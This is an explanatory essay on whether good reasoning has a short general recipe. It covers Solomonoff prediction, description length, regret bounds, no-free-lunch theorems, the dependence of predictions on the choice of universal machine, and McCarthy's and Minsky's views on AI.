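# Is There a Short, General Recipe for Good Reasoning?

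## What does it mean to say that good reasoning has a short recipe?

The short-recipe view of reasoning holds that a short, general procedure captures good reasoning and that, given unlimited hardware, no other method does substantially better. Reasoning here covers predicting what comes next, solving problems and choosing what to do. The view took a mathematical form in the 1960s, when the American researcher Ray Solomonoff designed a general rule for prediction. Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued over the related question of whether a machine that thinks as well as a person needs a few deep ideas or many small ones.

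The claim has four parts: the recipe is short, it is general, no rival does much better, and the hardware is unlimited.

Any finite set of reasoning skills can be written as a table that pairs every question with a good answer. Nobody would call such a table a recipe, and requiring the recipe to be short excludes it.

Generality is harder to achieve. Schoolchildren learn a short recipe for long division, but it works only for long division. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, John McCarthy illustrated the difficulty with an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner wants the student to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. A student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time the fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody can list in advance all the facts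 that might be relevant to such a problem, so a general recipe has to work without that list.

The clause about rivals excludes recipes that are short and general but bad, such as "Expect tomorrow to be like today," which applies to everything and often fails. In the theory of prediction, "not much better" usually means that when the recipe and a rival bet on the same events, the recipe's total losses never exceed the rival's by more than a fixed amount, however long the betting goes on. The amount may differ between rivals.

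Unlimited hardware, finally, means that time and memory cost nothing. This is a large concession, since it admits procedures that nobody could ever run.

### Programs and the machines that run them

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, likened hardware to a stereo system and programs to the music it plays. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer. It uses a translating program to convert the other computer's instructions, one at a time, into instructions it can execute. Translation makes programs run more slowly, as Johnson noted of Lisp, the language that McCarthy invented for AI work, but this doesn't matter if there is no limit on time. So if any ordinary computer could follow a recipe for good reasoning, then every universal machine could.

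A procedure is computable if some program can carry it out and always finish, as with multiplication. Mathematicians have proved that no program can determine, for every equation built from several unknowns by adding and multiplying, whether whole numbers solve it. A program can try one combination of whole numbers after another, and it will eventually find a solution if one exists. If none exists, the program runs forever without ever establishing that. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) points out that people do no better, since they solve many of these problems but cannot guarantee that they will solve an arbitrary one.

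A rule can be short and definite even if no program can follow it ("answer yes if the equation has a solution, and no otherwise"). An ideal rule can be of this kind because it is defined without regard to how much computation it needs, but an efficient program cannot, because it has to reason well on hardware that someone could build.

### How to measure shortness

Mathematicians measure the shortness of a thing by its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, in a chosen programming language. Here are two strings of 32 digits:

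    01010101010101010101010101010101
    10011010111000100111010001011011

The instruction "print 01 sixteen times" produces the upper string. The lower string looks like a series of coin tosses, and the obvious program for it contains all 32 digits. The difference in program length is small for strings this short. If both strings were a million digits long, the patterned one would still need only a line of code, while a million real coin tosses would almost certainly need a program about a million bits long.

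Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

Something can look complicated and still have a short description, though. The digits of pi look random, but a few lines of code can generate as many of them as anyone wants. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, notes that in the sixteenth century only a foolish optimist would have expected a few principles to cover planets, comets and stars. Newton's law of gravitation later covered all of them, and the tides too. The variety of human thought is therefore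 weak evidence that its explanation must be long.

Failing to find a short recipe also proves little. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who invented description length independently of Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov, explained in an interview with Mind Matters, *How did Ray Solomonoff Kickstart Algorithmic Information Theory?* (2021), that a shortest program always exists but that finding it is impossible in general. Someone who has a short recipe can settle the matter by showing it, but someone who believes there is none has no comparable way to do so.

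The length of a recipe depends on the language it is written in. A programmer could invent a language in which a single symbol means "reason well", and the recipe would then be one symbol long. Switching languages changes the length of a description by at most the length of a program that translates between them. That fixed amount hardly matters for a string of a million digits, but it matters a great deal for a hundred-line recipe. The claim that good reasoning has a short recipe is therefore meaningful only if the language is an ordinary one, such as Python, that nobody designed with the recipe in mind.

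### Where a reasoner starts

A reasoner cannot work out what to believe from evidence alone. Suppose a coin that is either fair or two-headed lands heads ten times in a row. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this, and a two-headed coin is certain to. Someone who began by giving the two-headed coin a chance of 1 in 100 should now put it at about 91 per cent, while someone who began at one in a million should put it at about 0.1 per cent. Both have seen the same tosses and done the arithmetic correctly, but they began with different priors, the weights a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data.

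With coins, experience of pocket change and conjurors supplies a prior. A general recipe needs a prior that works for every subject, including those the reasoner knows nothing about yet. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) describes Solomonoff's proposal as a single prior that can replace each particular one. Hypotheses are written as programs, and each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so a 100-bit program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁰. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) notes that a definition of the resulting ideal learner fits easily in 100 lines of Python.

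### The learner and what it learns

A short learning program can acquire a large amount of knowledge, so the amount an adult knows doesn't rule out a recipe of a hundred lines. For example, a program of perhaps ten lines can go through a text and count, for every pair of characters, which character comes next. With 26 letters and a space, it fills a table of 27 × 27 × 27, or 19,683, counts. Although neither language is written into the program, the table predicts English spelling tolerably well after a few English novels, and Finnish spelling after Finnish novels.

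In the same example, the program and the novels together determine the table, so the table's description length can exceed their combined description length by at most a small constant. Whatever the table contains beyond the ten lines of the program came from the novels. A short recipe for reasoning is therefore compatible with an enormous body of learned knowledge, and the size of that body is not by itself an argument against the recipe. Someone who had the recipe would still have to gather the data.

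### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that good reasoning has a short recipe may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that a short ideal rule exists. A stronger one is that a short efficient program exists. The strongest is that people can also find that program and understand why it works.

Chess shows that a short ideal rule doesn't tell us how long a good practical program has to be. The ideal rule is to follow every legal move, every reply and every reply to that until the game ends, then choose the move whose worst outcome is best. With the rules of chess included, it fills a page or two, and no opponent can improve on it. But the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games, so programmers have looked for ways to search less. *John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2012) describes one that McCarthy devised. Once a player sees that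 a move would let the opponent capture the queen, there is usually no point in considering the opponent's other replies. In his 2007 article, McCarthy reckoned that even with such shortcuts, beating a world champion by brute force took examining 200 million positions a second, plus some reliable rules of thumb.

Every practical program could be long even though the ideal rule is short. Imagine a lock that opens to one combination of 1,000 digits, chosen by rolling dice. "Try every combination" is a short rule that always succeeds with unlimited hardware, but it is far too slow on real hardware. A machine that makes 10²⁰ attempts covers only 20 digits' worth of possibilities, so a program that opens the lock in that many attempts must already contain about 980 digits of the answer and can't be short.

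If the locksmith instead computes the 1,000 digits from a secret 100-digit number using a good scrambling formula, there is a much shorter efficient program, which consists of the formula and the secret number. But if the formula is good enough, a burglar who doesn't know the number cannot find this program, because there is no better way to search than to try the 10¹⁰⁰ candidates.

People can also find a recipe for good reasoning without understanding it. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) allowed that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without the understanding he hoped to gain from logic.

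The more good reasoning depends on many separate tricks with no common source, the more it resembles the lock whose combination was chosen by rolling dice. Two founders of AI disagreed about how much it depends on such tricks.

### McCarthy's Einsteins and Minsky's diversity

McCarthy, who proposed the name "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, thought the field still needed ideas like those that great theorists had given physics. Human-level AI, he said, might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the breakthroughs. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates a version of the remark to 1978 and reads it as resigned. But the estimate is also rather small, at fewer than ten great scientists and a third of one great engineering effort. In Johnson's account of a 1984 conference,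 McCarthy suggested an even smaller number, wondering whether "all we lack is one Einstein", though he thought long, slow progress like that in genetics was more likely.

He did not expect the missing ideas to be about hardware. In his 2004 slides he put the wait at "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", and said that neither a thousandfold gain in computer speed nor bigger neural networks would suffice. In 2007 he wrote that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. His view requires that an efficient program exist, which is a much bolder claim than that an ideal rule exists.

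McCarthy also wanted knowledge stored as sentences in a logical language, Nilsson reports, separate from the programs that use it. The reasoning part could then be small. *From Here to Human-Level AI* suggests that a generally intelligent logical program "probably needs only" three kinds of mechanism. The first is ordinary deduction. The second draws conclusions that new facts can overturn, such as concluding that a bird flies and then learning that it is a penguin. The third moves between contexts, so that "Holmes" can name a judge in a discussion of American law and the judge's father, a poet, in a discussion of literature. The vocabulary of the stored knowledge, meaning its particular functions and predicates, would handle everything else.

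The main weakness of McCarthy's position was speed. General theorem-proving programs ran very slowly, and the fast ones relied on specialised rules of thumb. His ideal was a general reasoner that could take advice and then run at a fixed fraction of a specialist program's speed, say a twentieth. He admitted that in almost forty years neither he nor anyone else had begun to make programs accept such advice in the form he had first proposed. The 2004 slides list a "General theory of special tricks" among the things wanted, which fairly describes what his position lacked.

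Marvin Minsky, who helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop and founded the AI laboratory at MIT with McCarthy, came to expect no such theory. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his 1980s book *The Society of Mind*, he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers that "the trick is that there is no trick". He wrote that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". He thought a mind consists of many effective but flawed methods, some of which use machinery inherited from fish and reptiles. People learn several ways to reach the same kind of goal. When one way of looking at a problem fails, they switch to another, and they remember how a method went wrong so that they can suppress it next time. On this view, people appear to have a general ability because they always have something else to try.

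In an interview for Web of Stories, Minsky said that animals have no survival instinct, only a collection of mechanisms that help in different situations. He thought the mind was also a collection of mechanisms. *Examining the Society of Mind*, a review of his book *The Society of Mind*, lists things Minsky declined to look for, including a universal method of inference and a unifying mathematical theory.

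The two men's views were closer than the slogans suggest. When asked whether intelligence is a single thing, McCarthy also said no, and he spoke of mechanisms in the plural. They disagreed about how many mechanisms there are and whether one framework holds them together. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), an interviewer asked whether a combination of the field's rival approaches might be useful. McCarthy said that he did not know, and added, "I think logic is fundamental."

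Minsky greatly admired the short ideal rule. In a 2010 remark quoted at the top of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's web page *Algorithmic Information Theory*, he called the work of Chaitin, Solomonoff and Kolmogorov on probability the most important discovery since the logician Kurt Gödel. Chaitin, who sat on a panel with Minsky at about that time, recalled to Mind Matters that Minsky thought the perfect version would take an infinite amount of computing, suspected that good approximations existed, and wanted people to look for them. Minsky could consistently accept that a few lines define the best possible predictor and still hold that human minds, which have finite brains and limited time, get their power from something else.

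## Is there one prediction rule that no other rule beats by much?

Solomonoff prediction is a rule that no other prediction rule beats by much, and the central proof takes three lines. It gives a weight to every hypothesis that a program can express and predicts with the weighted average, instead of looking for the single best hypothesis.

The usual setting is a sequence of 0s and 1s that arrives one bit at a time. Before each bit, a predictor gives the probability that it will be a 1. Many problems can be put in this form. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that predicting tomorrow's weather, classifying objects and fitting curves are all problems of continuing a sequence, once the past observations are listed in order.

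### Averaging over hypotheses

The procedure works for any list of hypotheses, long or short:

1. List the hypotheses. Each one must give a probability for the next bit, whatever has come before.
2. Give each hypothesis a starting weight above zero. The weights may add up to at most 1.
3. Predict the next bit with the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities.
4. When the bit arrives, multiply each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to that bit.
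5. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 3.

Suppose we have three hypotheses about a sequence that runs 0101 and so on. Under "Coin", each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Under "Zeros", every bit is certain to be 0. Under "Alternation", the sequence is certain to be 010101 forever. Their starting weights are 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, respectively.

| Bits seen so far | Coin | Zeros | Alternation | Average's probability for the bit that comes next |
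|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 (for 0) |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 (for 1) |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 (for 0) |
| 010 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 (for 1) |
| 0101 | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 9/10 (for 0) |

The opening 0 raises the weights of Zeros and Alternation relative to Coin's, because both gave it probability 1. The 1 that follows reduces the weight of Zeros to zero, and it stays there because later updates only multiply it. From then on, every bit halves Coin's weight relative to Alternation's. After 20 bits, Alternation has about 0.999996 of the total weight, although it started with the smallest weight of the three.

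A single formula does the same work. Write w(i) for the starting weight of hypothesis i, and μᵢ(x) for the probability it gives to the entire sequence x. The average, or mixture, gives x the probability

    ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. For 0101 this comes to 1/2 × 1/16 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/8 × 1, or 5/32. For 01010 it comes to 9/64. The probability that a 0 follows 0101 is the ratio of 9/64 to 5/32, which is 9/10, as in the last row of the table.

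### Why no rival gets far ahead

We can compare predictors by their logarithmic loss. The loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 3/4 gives a loss of about 0.4 bits. A prediction made with certainty has zero loss if it is right and infinite loss if it is wrong. Logarithms turn products into sums, so a predictor's total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the entire sequence. On the sequence 0101, Coin loses 4 bits, Alternation loses none, and the mixture loses −log₂(5/32), or about 2.7 bits.

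The regret of the mixture against a rival is its total loss minus the rival's. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a limit on it from the fact that a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them:

    ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x)
    −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ w(i) − log₂ μᵢ(x)
    regret against rival i ≤ −log₂ w(i)

Alternation started with a weight of 1/8, so the mixture's loss can never exceed Alternation's by more than 3 bits. If the alternating pattern continues, the mixture's loss rises from 2.7 bits towards 3 but never reaches it.

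The proof is perhaps easier to see with money. A gambler with one dollar bets on each bit at even odds. The gambler splits the dollar among the three hypotheses in proportion to their starting weights, then bets each share and its winnings according to its hypothesis. Alternation's share is 12.5 cents, so whatever the bits are, the gambler ends up with at least an eighth of what betting the full dollar on Alternation would have made.

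If a rival rule has a starting weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, its total lead over the mixture can never exceed 50 bits, however much data arrives. It would gain that much by foreseeing 50 coin tosses that the mixture could only guess at. Over a million predictions, the lead averages at most 0.00005 bits per prediction.

This guarantee is worthless for the first 50 predictions, because a predictor that always answers "fifty-fifty" loses only 50 bits in that time and so can't be more than 50 bits behind any rival. But on an endless run of zeros, the fifty-fifty predictor falls another bit behind Zeros at every step, so the gap grows without limit. The mixture's regret against each rival on the list stays below a constant fixed for that rival, a property called dominance.

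The bound holds without any assumption about where the data come from. Sterkenburg compares it with what the philosopher Hans Reichenbach hoped to show. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that learning from experience will succeed, but he wanted to show that it succeeds if any method does. His candidate, which projected observed frequencies into the future, convinced few people. The mixture comes closer to what he wanted, because whenever a rival on the list has a low total loss, the mixture's total loss is also low, up to the constant.

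### From three hypotheses to all programs

A list of three hypotheses is not a general recipe. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed using computer programs to get one. He offered several versions and warned that he had few rigorous results. One version averaged over every computable prediction method. He guessed that on very long sequences this version would do about as well as any other method, and the regret bound makes that guess precise.

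The version that became famous starts with a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and prints its output as it goes. Someone tosses a fair coin to produce the program. The starting probability of a sequence x is then the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

    M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x. To avoid double counting, it leaves out any program that would still make the machine print all of x without its last bit. A sequence gets a high probability if it has a short program or very many longer ones.

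This amounts to a weighted list of hypotheses, though it looks different. Suppose a 50-bit instruction makes the machine imitate a certain rival from then on, using any further coin tosses as the rival's source of randomness. The tosses produce this instruction with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. So M contains the rival with a weight of at least 2⁻⁵⁰, and the three-line proof applies unchanged.

The rival rules on this list include programs that learn, such as the ten-line program that counts which character follows which, and any statistical method that starts from a computable prior and updates it correctly. Vitányi notes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that Solomonoff's single prior yields almost the same predictions as any of these computable priors.

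A rival rule with a long program can still build up a very large lead over Solomonoff's rule. A program containing a gigabyte of incompressible facts is about 8 billion bits long, so the bound allows it to get about 8 billion bits ahead. The lead comes from starting with knowledge that Solomonoff's rule has to learn from the data.

Solomonoff's scheme also had a technical gap. Some programs print a few bits and then compute forever without printing another, and no program can find and remove them all. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, gave the theory its rigorous form around 1970 by keeping them. In his version, the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that no more bits are printed. A program also no longer has to calculate a hypothesis's probabilities to any desired accuracy. It can produce estimates that rise towards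 the right values without ever showing how close they are. This larger class of hypotheses is useful because a suitably weighted mixture of all its members is also a member, which isn't true of the class of fully computable hypotheses. The drawback is that no program can calculate the rule's predictions exactly.

### How close the predictions come to the truth

Regret compares the rule with its rivals. If a random process that some program can simulate produces the data, we can also compare the rule's probabilities with the true ones. Solomonoff proved a theorem about this in 1978. Thirty years later Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restated it for a version of the rule that he had rescaled so that the two probabilities add up to 1. At each step, take the difference between the rule's probability for a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The expected sum of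 these squares over the entire run is at most

    −½ ln w ≈ ½ K ln 2

Here w is the weight that the rule gives to the true process, and K is the description length of that process in bits.

For a process that takes 50 bits to describe, the limit on the sum is about 17.3. A prediction that misses the true probability by a tenth or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the rule should make fewer than about 1,750 such misses on average, even over an endless sequence. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. However, the result assumes a computable source and holds on average, while the regret bound holds for every sequence.

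The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Solomonoff imagined asking the system about algebra until its mistakes became rare and then switching to linguistics. He pointed out that mistakes might then become more frequent again, because a source that can answer questions on both subjects has a longer description than one that can answer only on algebra. K is therefore larger than it would be for algebra alone, and the higher limit allows more mistakes.

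### Where rivals still win

No rule, including Solomonoff's, can be the best predictor on every sequence. Young (2026) gives the simplest case in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. A machine that prints only zeros loses nothing on a sequence of zeros, while Solomonoff's rule must lose something because it keeps some weight on other possibilities. Any predictor that is certain of a pattern from the start also beats Solomonoff's rule when that pattern occurs. The predictor's advantage is always less than the length of the instruction that makes the universal machine imitate it, but its losses on other sequences are unlimited.

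Dominance doesn't guarantee agreement either. Solomonoff's rule has many versions, one for each choice of universal machine, and each version dominates all the others. The total losses of any two versions therefore stay within a fixed distance of each other on any sequence. But Sterkenburg (2018) proved in *Universal Prediction* that for every universal machine there is another one, and an endless sequence, for which the two versions' predictions never settle into agreement. Their total losses stay close because each version's larger losses at some steps are offset by smaller losses at others.

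The proof builds on work by Hutter and Muchnik, who constructed a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness but on which a version of the rule fails to converge to the right probabilities. If a computable process generates the data, the chance of meeting such a sequence is zero. Still, in the same paper, *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, they also construct a predictor that lacks dominance but converges on all the random sequences in question. So dominance is not the only property one might want in a predictor, since a rule without it can converge where a rule with it fails.

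The constant limit on regret also depends on scoring predictions by logarithmic loss. Sterkenburg notes that with other ways of scoring, a constant limit requires a different way of updating the weights, if one is possible at all. A forecaster who cares only about the number of wrong yes-or-no answers can't assume the result applies.

### Do short programs deserve the credit?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler explanations. It's hard to justify without assuming that the world is simple, which a sceptic would question. Solomonoff cited the razor as a reason to give sequences with short programs a high probability, and many of his followers have thought that his theory also explains why the razor works. Rathmanner and Hutter defend weights of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the hypothesis's description length, because they "do justice to both Occam and Epicurus". Epicurus taught that we should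 keep every theory that fits the observations. With these weights, every computable hypothesis gets some weight, and simpler ones get more.

They also show how treating all programs alike can produce a preference for short ones. Suppose that some program of exactly 100 bits produced the data, and give all 2¹⁰⁰ such programs the same weight. A program that needs only 10 bits appears 2⁹⁰ times among them, once for each way of filling the 90 bits it doesn't use. A program that needs 20 bits appears 2⁸⁰ times, so the shorter program gets 1,024 times as much weight.

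Together with the convergence theorem, this seems to justify the razor. Predictors that prefer short programs are reliable whenever the source is computable. The textbook writers Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, whom Sterkenburg quotes, concluded that "compression is almost always the best strategy" for prediction methods like Solomonoff's.

Sterkenburg replies that the regret bound depends on dominance. Its proof used only the fact that every rival has a positive weight, not the length of any rival's program. The weights of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8 in the example above were arbitrary, and the bound still held. He also relies on a theorem that describes the same family of predictors in two ways, as universal machines with coin-toss input and as mixtures with any computable choice of positive weights over Levin's hypotheses. The second description doesn't mention length. In the justification of the razor,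 "these predictors prefer simplicity" therefore amounts to "these predictors assume a source in Levin's class", and the conclusion is only that they are reliable when that assumption holds.

The argument from equal treatment has a similar weakness, because it depends on the fair coin. Someone could instead feed the universal machines flips of a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. Across all universal machines, this produces the same family of predictors as before. But with this coin, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35 and a program of two 0s only 0.01, so the shorter program no longer gets the larger weight.

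Sterkenburg seems right about where the guarantee comes from. If we raise the weight of the rival at 2⁻⁵⁰ to one half, and halve all the other weights to make room, the limit on regret against that rival falls from 50 bits to 1, while the limit for every other rival rises by only one bit. This holds however long or ugly the favoured program is.

But this can't be done for most long programs. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,024 or above. There are infinitely many long programs, so nearly all of them must have very small weights. Rathmanner and Hutter make the stronger claim that any other reasonable prior gives bounds that are about the same or weaker. If so, weighting by length keeps the constants about as small as a general rule can make them, though the constants would exist without it.

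How far this supports Occam's razor depends on the difference allowed by "approximately", a fixed amount that varies with the programming language. Sterkenburg adds that any set of weights corresponds to some way of measuring length, since a hypothesis with a weight of 1/8 has a 3-bit description in a suitable code. Anyone can therefore present their favourite weights as a preference for simplicity, and the advice to prefer short descriptions rules nothing out until someone specifies the code.

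## What does the rule have to assume about the world?

No prediction rule can beat guesswork in a world where every sequence is equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with three days of breakfast. Each morning someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty (1) or not (0), using only the record of previous mornings. There are eight possible sequences of three days. There are 128 possible rules, since a rule has to choose one of two guesses for each of the seven records it might have in front of it, including the empty one. Here is how two of the rules do:

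| Sequence | Mistakes by "always guess 1" | Mistakes by "guess 1, then repeat the last result" |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 3 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 |

Both rules make 12 mistakes in 24 guesses, and so do the other 126 rules. After any beginning, half of the remaining sequences continue with a 1 and half with a 0, so guessing 1 is no better than guessing 0.

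In the 1990s David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, called no-free-lunch theorems, for learning from labelled examples. He and William Macready proved counterparts for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, which picks whichever method did best on held-back data, would then have no better formal justification than picking the method that did worst.

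Theorems showing that all predictors tie on average don't conflict with the regret bound, since a tie means that no rival beats Solomonoff's rule on average. The tie also depends on scoring predictors by counting their mistakes. Under logarithmic loss, a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability loses 1 bit at every step of a random sequence. One that always gives a 1 the probability 3/4 loses 0.4 bits half the time and 2 bits the other half, about 1.2 bits on average. Predictors that treat random data as noise therefore do better on it, and Solomonoff's rule soon treats it that way.

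### Is the world noise?

Giving every sequence the same probability is a strong assumption. It means that each bit is an independent toss of a fair coin, so even after a million zeros in a row, the next bit is equally likely to be a zero or a one. All learners therefore do equally well under this assumption, which critics cited by Sterkenburg and Grünwald called the definition of a universe in which learning is impossible.

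Wolpert anticipated the objection. He accepted that the real world probably favours some sequences, but argued that a departure from equal weights could help one algorithm as easily as another. Anyone who uses an algorithm would therefore have to show that the true weights suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because equal weights need justification as much as any others. They also see little reason to think that learning problems are drawn from a probability distribution at all.

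Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that real data are not noise. They first prove that if labels are random, a program's length almost always limits how far it can beat chance at predicting them. For example, a million random yes-or-no labels take a million bits to record. A 10,000-bit program can save only about 10,000 of those bits, or a hundredth of a bit per label, even if someone chose the program after seeing all the labels.

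Real labels can often be compressed. The researchers trained neural networks on collections of images and on tables of data, then counted the bits needed to record each network together with its errors. For the images and most of the tables, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels. They also rearranged tables, such as records of airline delays, into pictures whose neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and networks designed for vision still predicted well from them. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave number sequences probabilities that fell exponentially with the length of their formulas. Even untrained language models with random settings favoured repetitive sequences.

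This is good evidence that many datasets share some structure and that a single learner can exploit it. It can't prove that the next dataset will share it, since that conclusion is itself an induction. David Hume made the same point in the eighteenth century about every attempt to justify learning from experience by its past success. People also thought these datasets were worth collecting, perhaps because they expected to find patterns in them.

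Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build learners. They are right that the theorems give no reason to expect each problem to need its own method. But a weaker theorem shows, without assuming equal weights, that any rule that uses only data does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves a series of results about the limits of rules for predicting endless binary sequences. In the simplest case, a rule succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. After the last mistake, the rule's guesses match every later bit, so the rule and a finite beginning determine the entire sequence. There are only as many finite beginnings as there are whole numbers, but there are more endless sequences than whole numbers. Every rule therefore fails on far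 more sequences than it succeeds on. Each rule also has what Belot calls an evil twin, a rule that succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. One example is the rule that always makes the opposite guess.

A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make it succeed in some worlds and fail in others. Every rule that turns data into predictions has one, whether or not its designer stated it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't find this alarming, because many standard methods take a model, meaning a set of candidate hypotheses, as well as data. Theorems can then show that a method does about as well as the model allows, which is enough reason to prefer cross-validation to its reverse. But *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that although a method can be justified relative to a model, no model has an absolute justification.

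Solomonoff's rule comes with its own model, the list of all programs, so the user doesn't have to supply one. To expect the rule to find the truth, we have to assume that some program, perhaps using coin tosses, could have produced the data. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who knew of no reason to think nature "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The regret bound avoids this difficulty because it compares the rule with its rivals, and any rival that people can build is a program, whatever nature does.

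### Short in which language?

Which programs count as short depends on the machine that runs them, but only up to the length of a translating program. The exact statement is called the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

    |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K_U(x) is the description length of x on machine U.

The theorem covers all strings once the machines are fixed. If we instead fix the string and then choose the machines, Sterkenburg points out, the difference in description length "can be literally anything". For example, a string of a million coin tosses needs about a million bits on an ordinary machine. But we can design a machine that prints this string if its program starts with a 1. If the program starts with a 0, the machine drops the 0 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is universal,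 and the string has a description length of one bit on it. The same construction works for a billion tosses, so no single constant covers all pairs of machines.

The choice of machine also affects predictions. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what should follow ten zeros. In Python, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones, so another zero seems likely. On other machines, the second program is shorter. Neth compares this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which means green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" is a simpler hypothesis than "all emeralds are grue" only in a language that treats green as basic.

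Suppose a machine prints ten zeros and then endless ones if its program starts with a 1, and otherwise behaves like an ordinary machine. If the ordinary machine's prior gives ten zeros a probability of 1/50, then after ten zeros the altered machine's prior gives at least a 98 per cent chance that the next digit is a 1. This does little lasting harm, because another zero would rule out the endless ones and leave the altered predictor's total loss only 1 bit above the ordinary one's.

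A machine can do much more harm if it acts like the ordinary machine only when a program begins with a random million-bit password, and otherwise copies the program to its output. The resulting predictor treats the data as coin tosses until the evidence for something else outweighs a factor of 2^1,000,000. On a run of zeros, it would keep predicting roughly 50-50 for about a million bits. Yet this machine is universal, so the regret bound and the convergence theorem hold for its predictions, with larger constants.

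Even in ordinary programming languages, it can be unclear how short a program is. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that fits in 280 characters of PyTorch. But PyTorch is a large software library for building neural networks, and those 280 characters rely on its code. The model is short only if we count the library as part of the language.

Several researchers have looked for a natural machine. John Tromp designed a minimal language, binary lambda calculus, in which a program that can run every other program in the language takes fewer than 300 bits. A program that short can't contain a million-bit password, but other languages are also tiny and give different program lengths. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how they imitate one another. Contrived machines should be hard to imitate, so he studied a process in which universal machines imitate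 one another at random, to see which kinds turned up most often in the long run. He proved that over the set of all machines the process has no stable long-run frequencies, so it can't supply a ranking. Rathmanner and Hutter also explored what might make a machine natural, but Neth judges the result inconclusive.

The choice between two ordinary programming languages matters mostly when data are scarce. If translating each language into the other takes a 1,000-byte program, the shortest descriptions of the same data in the two languages differ in length by at most about 8,000 bits. That difference could still change every conclusion a scientist draws from a few dozen measurements.

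Defenders of Solomonoff's theory often reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions of any two versions of the rule converge with probability 1. Neth objects that this holds only for the ideal rule, which no program can carry out. Anyone using the rule has to pick a computable approximation, and every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that their predictions will ever agree. Each may even have to assign some probability to shared evidence moving them towards complete disagreement. So a defender can reply either that the choice of machine stops mattering or that we can approximate the rule, but can't rely on both.

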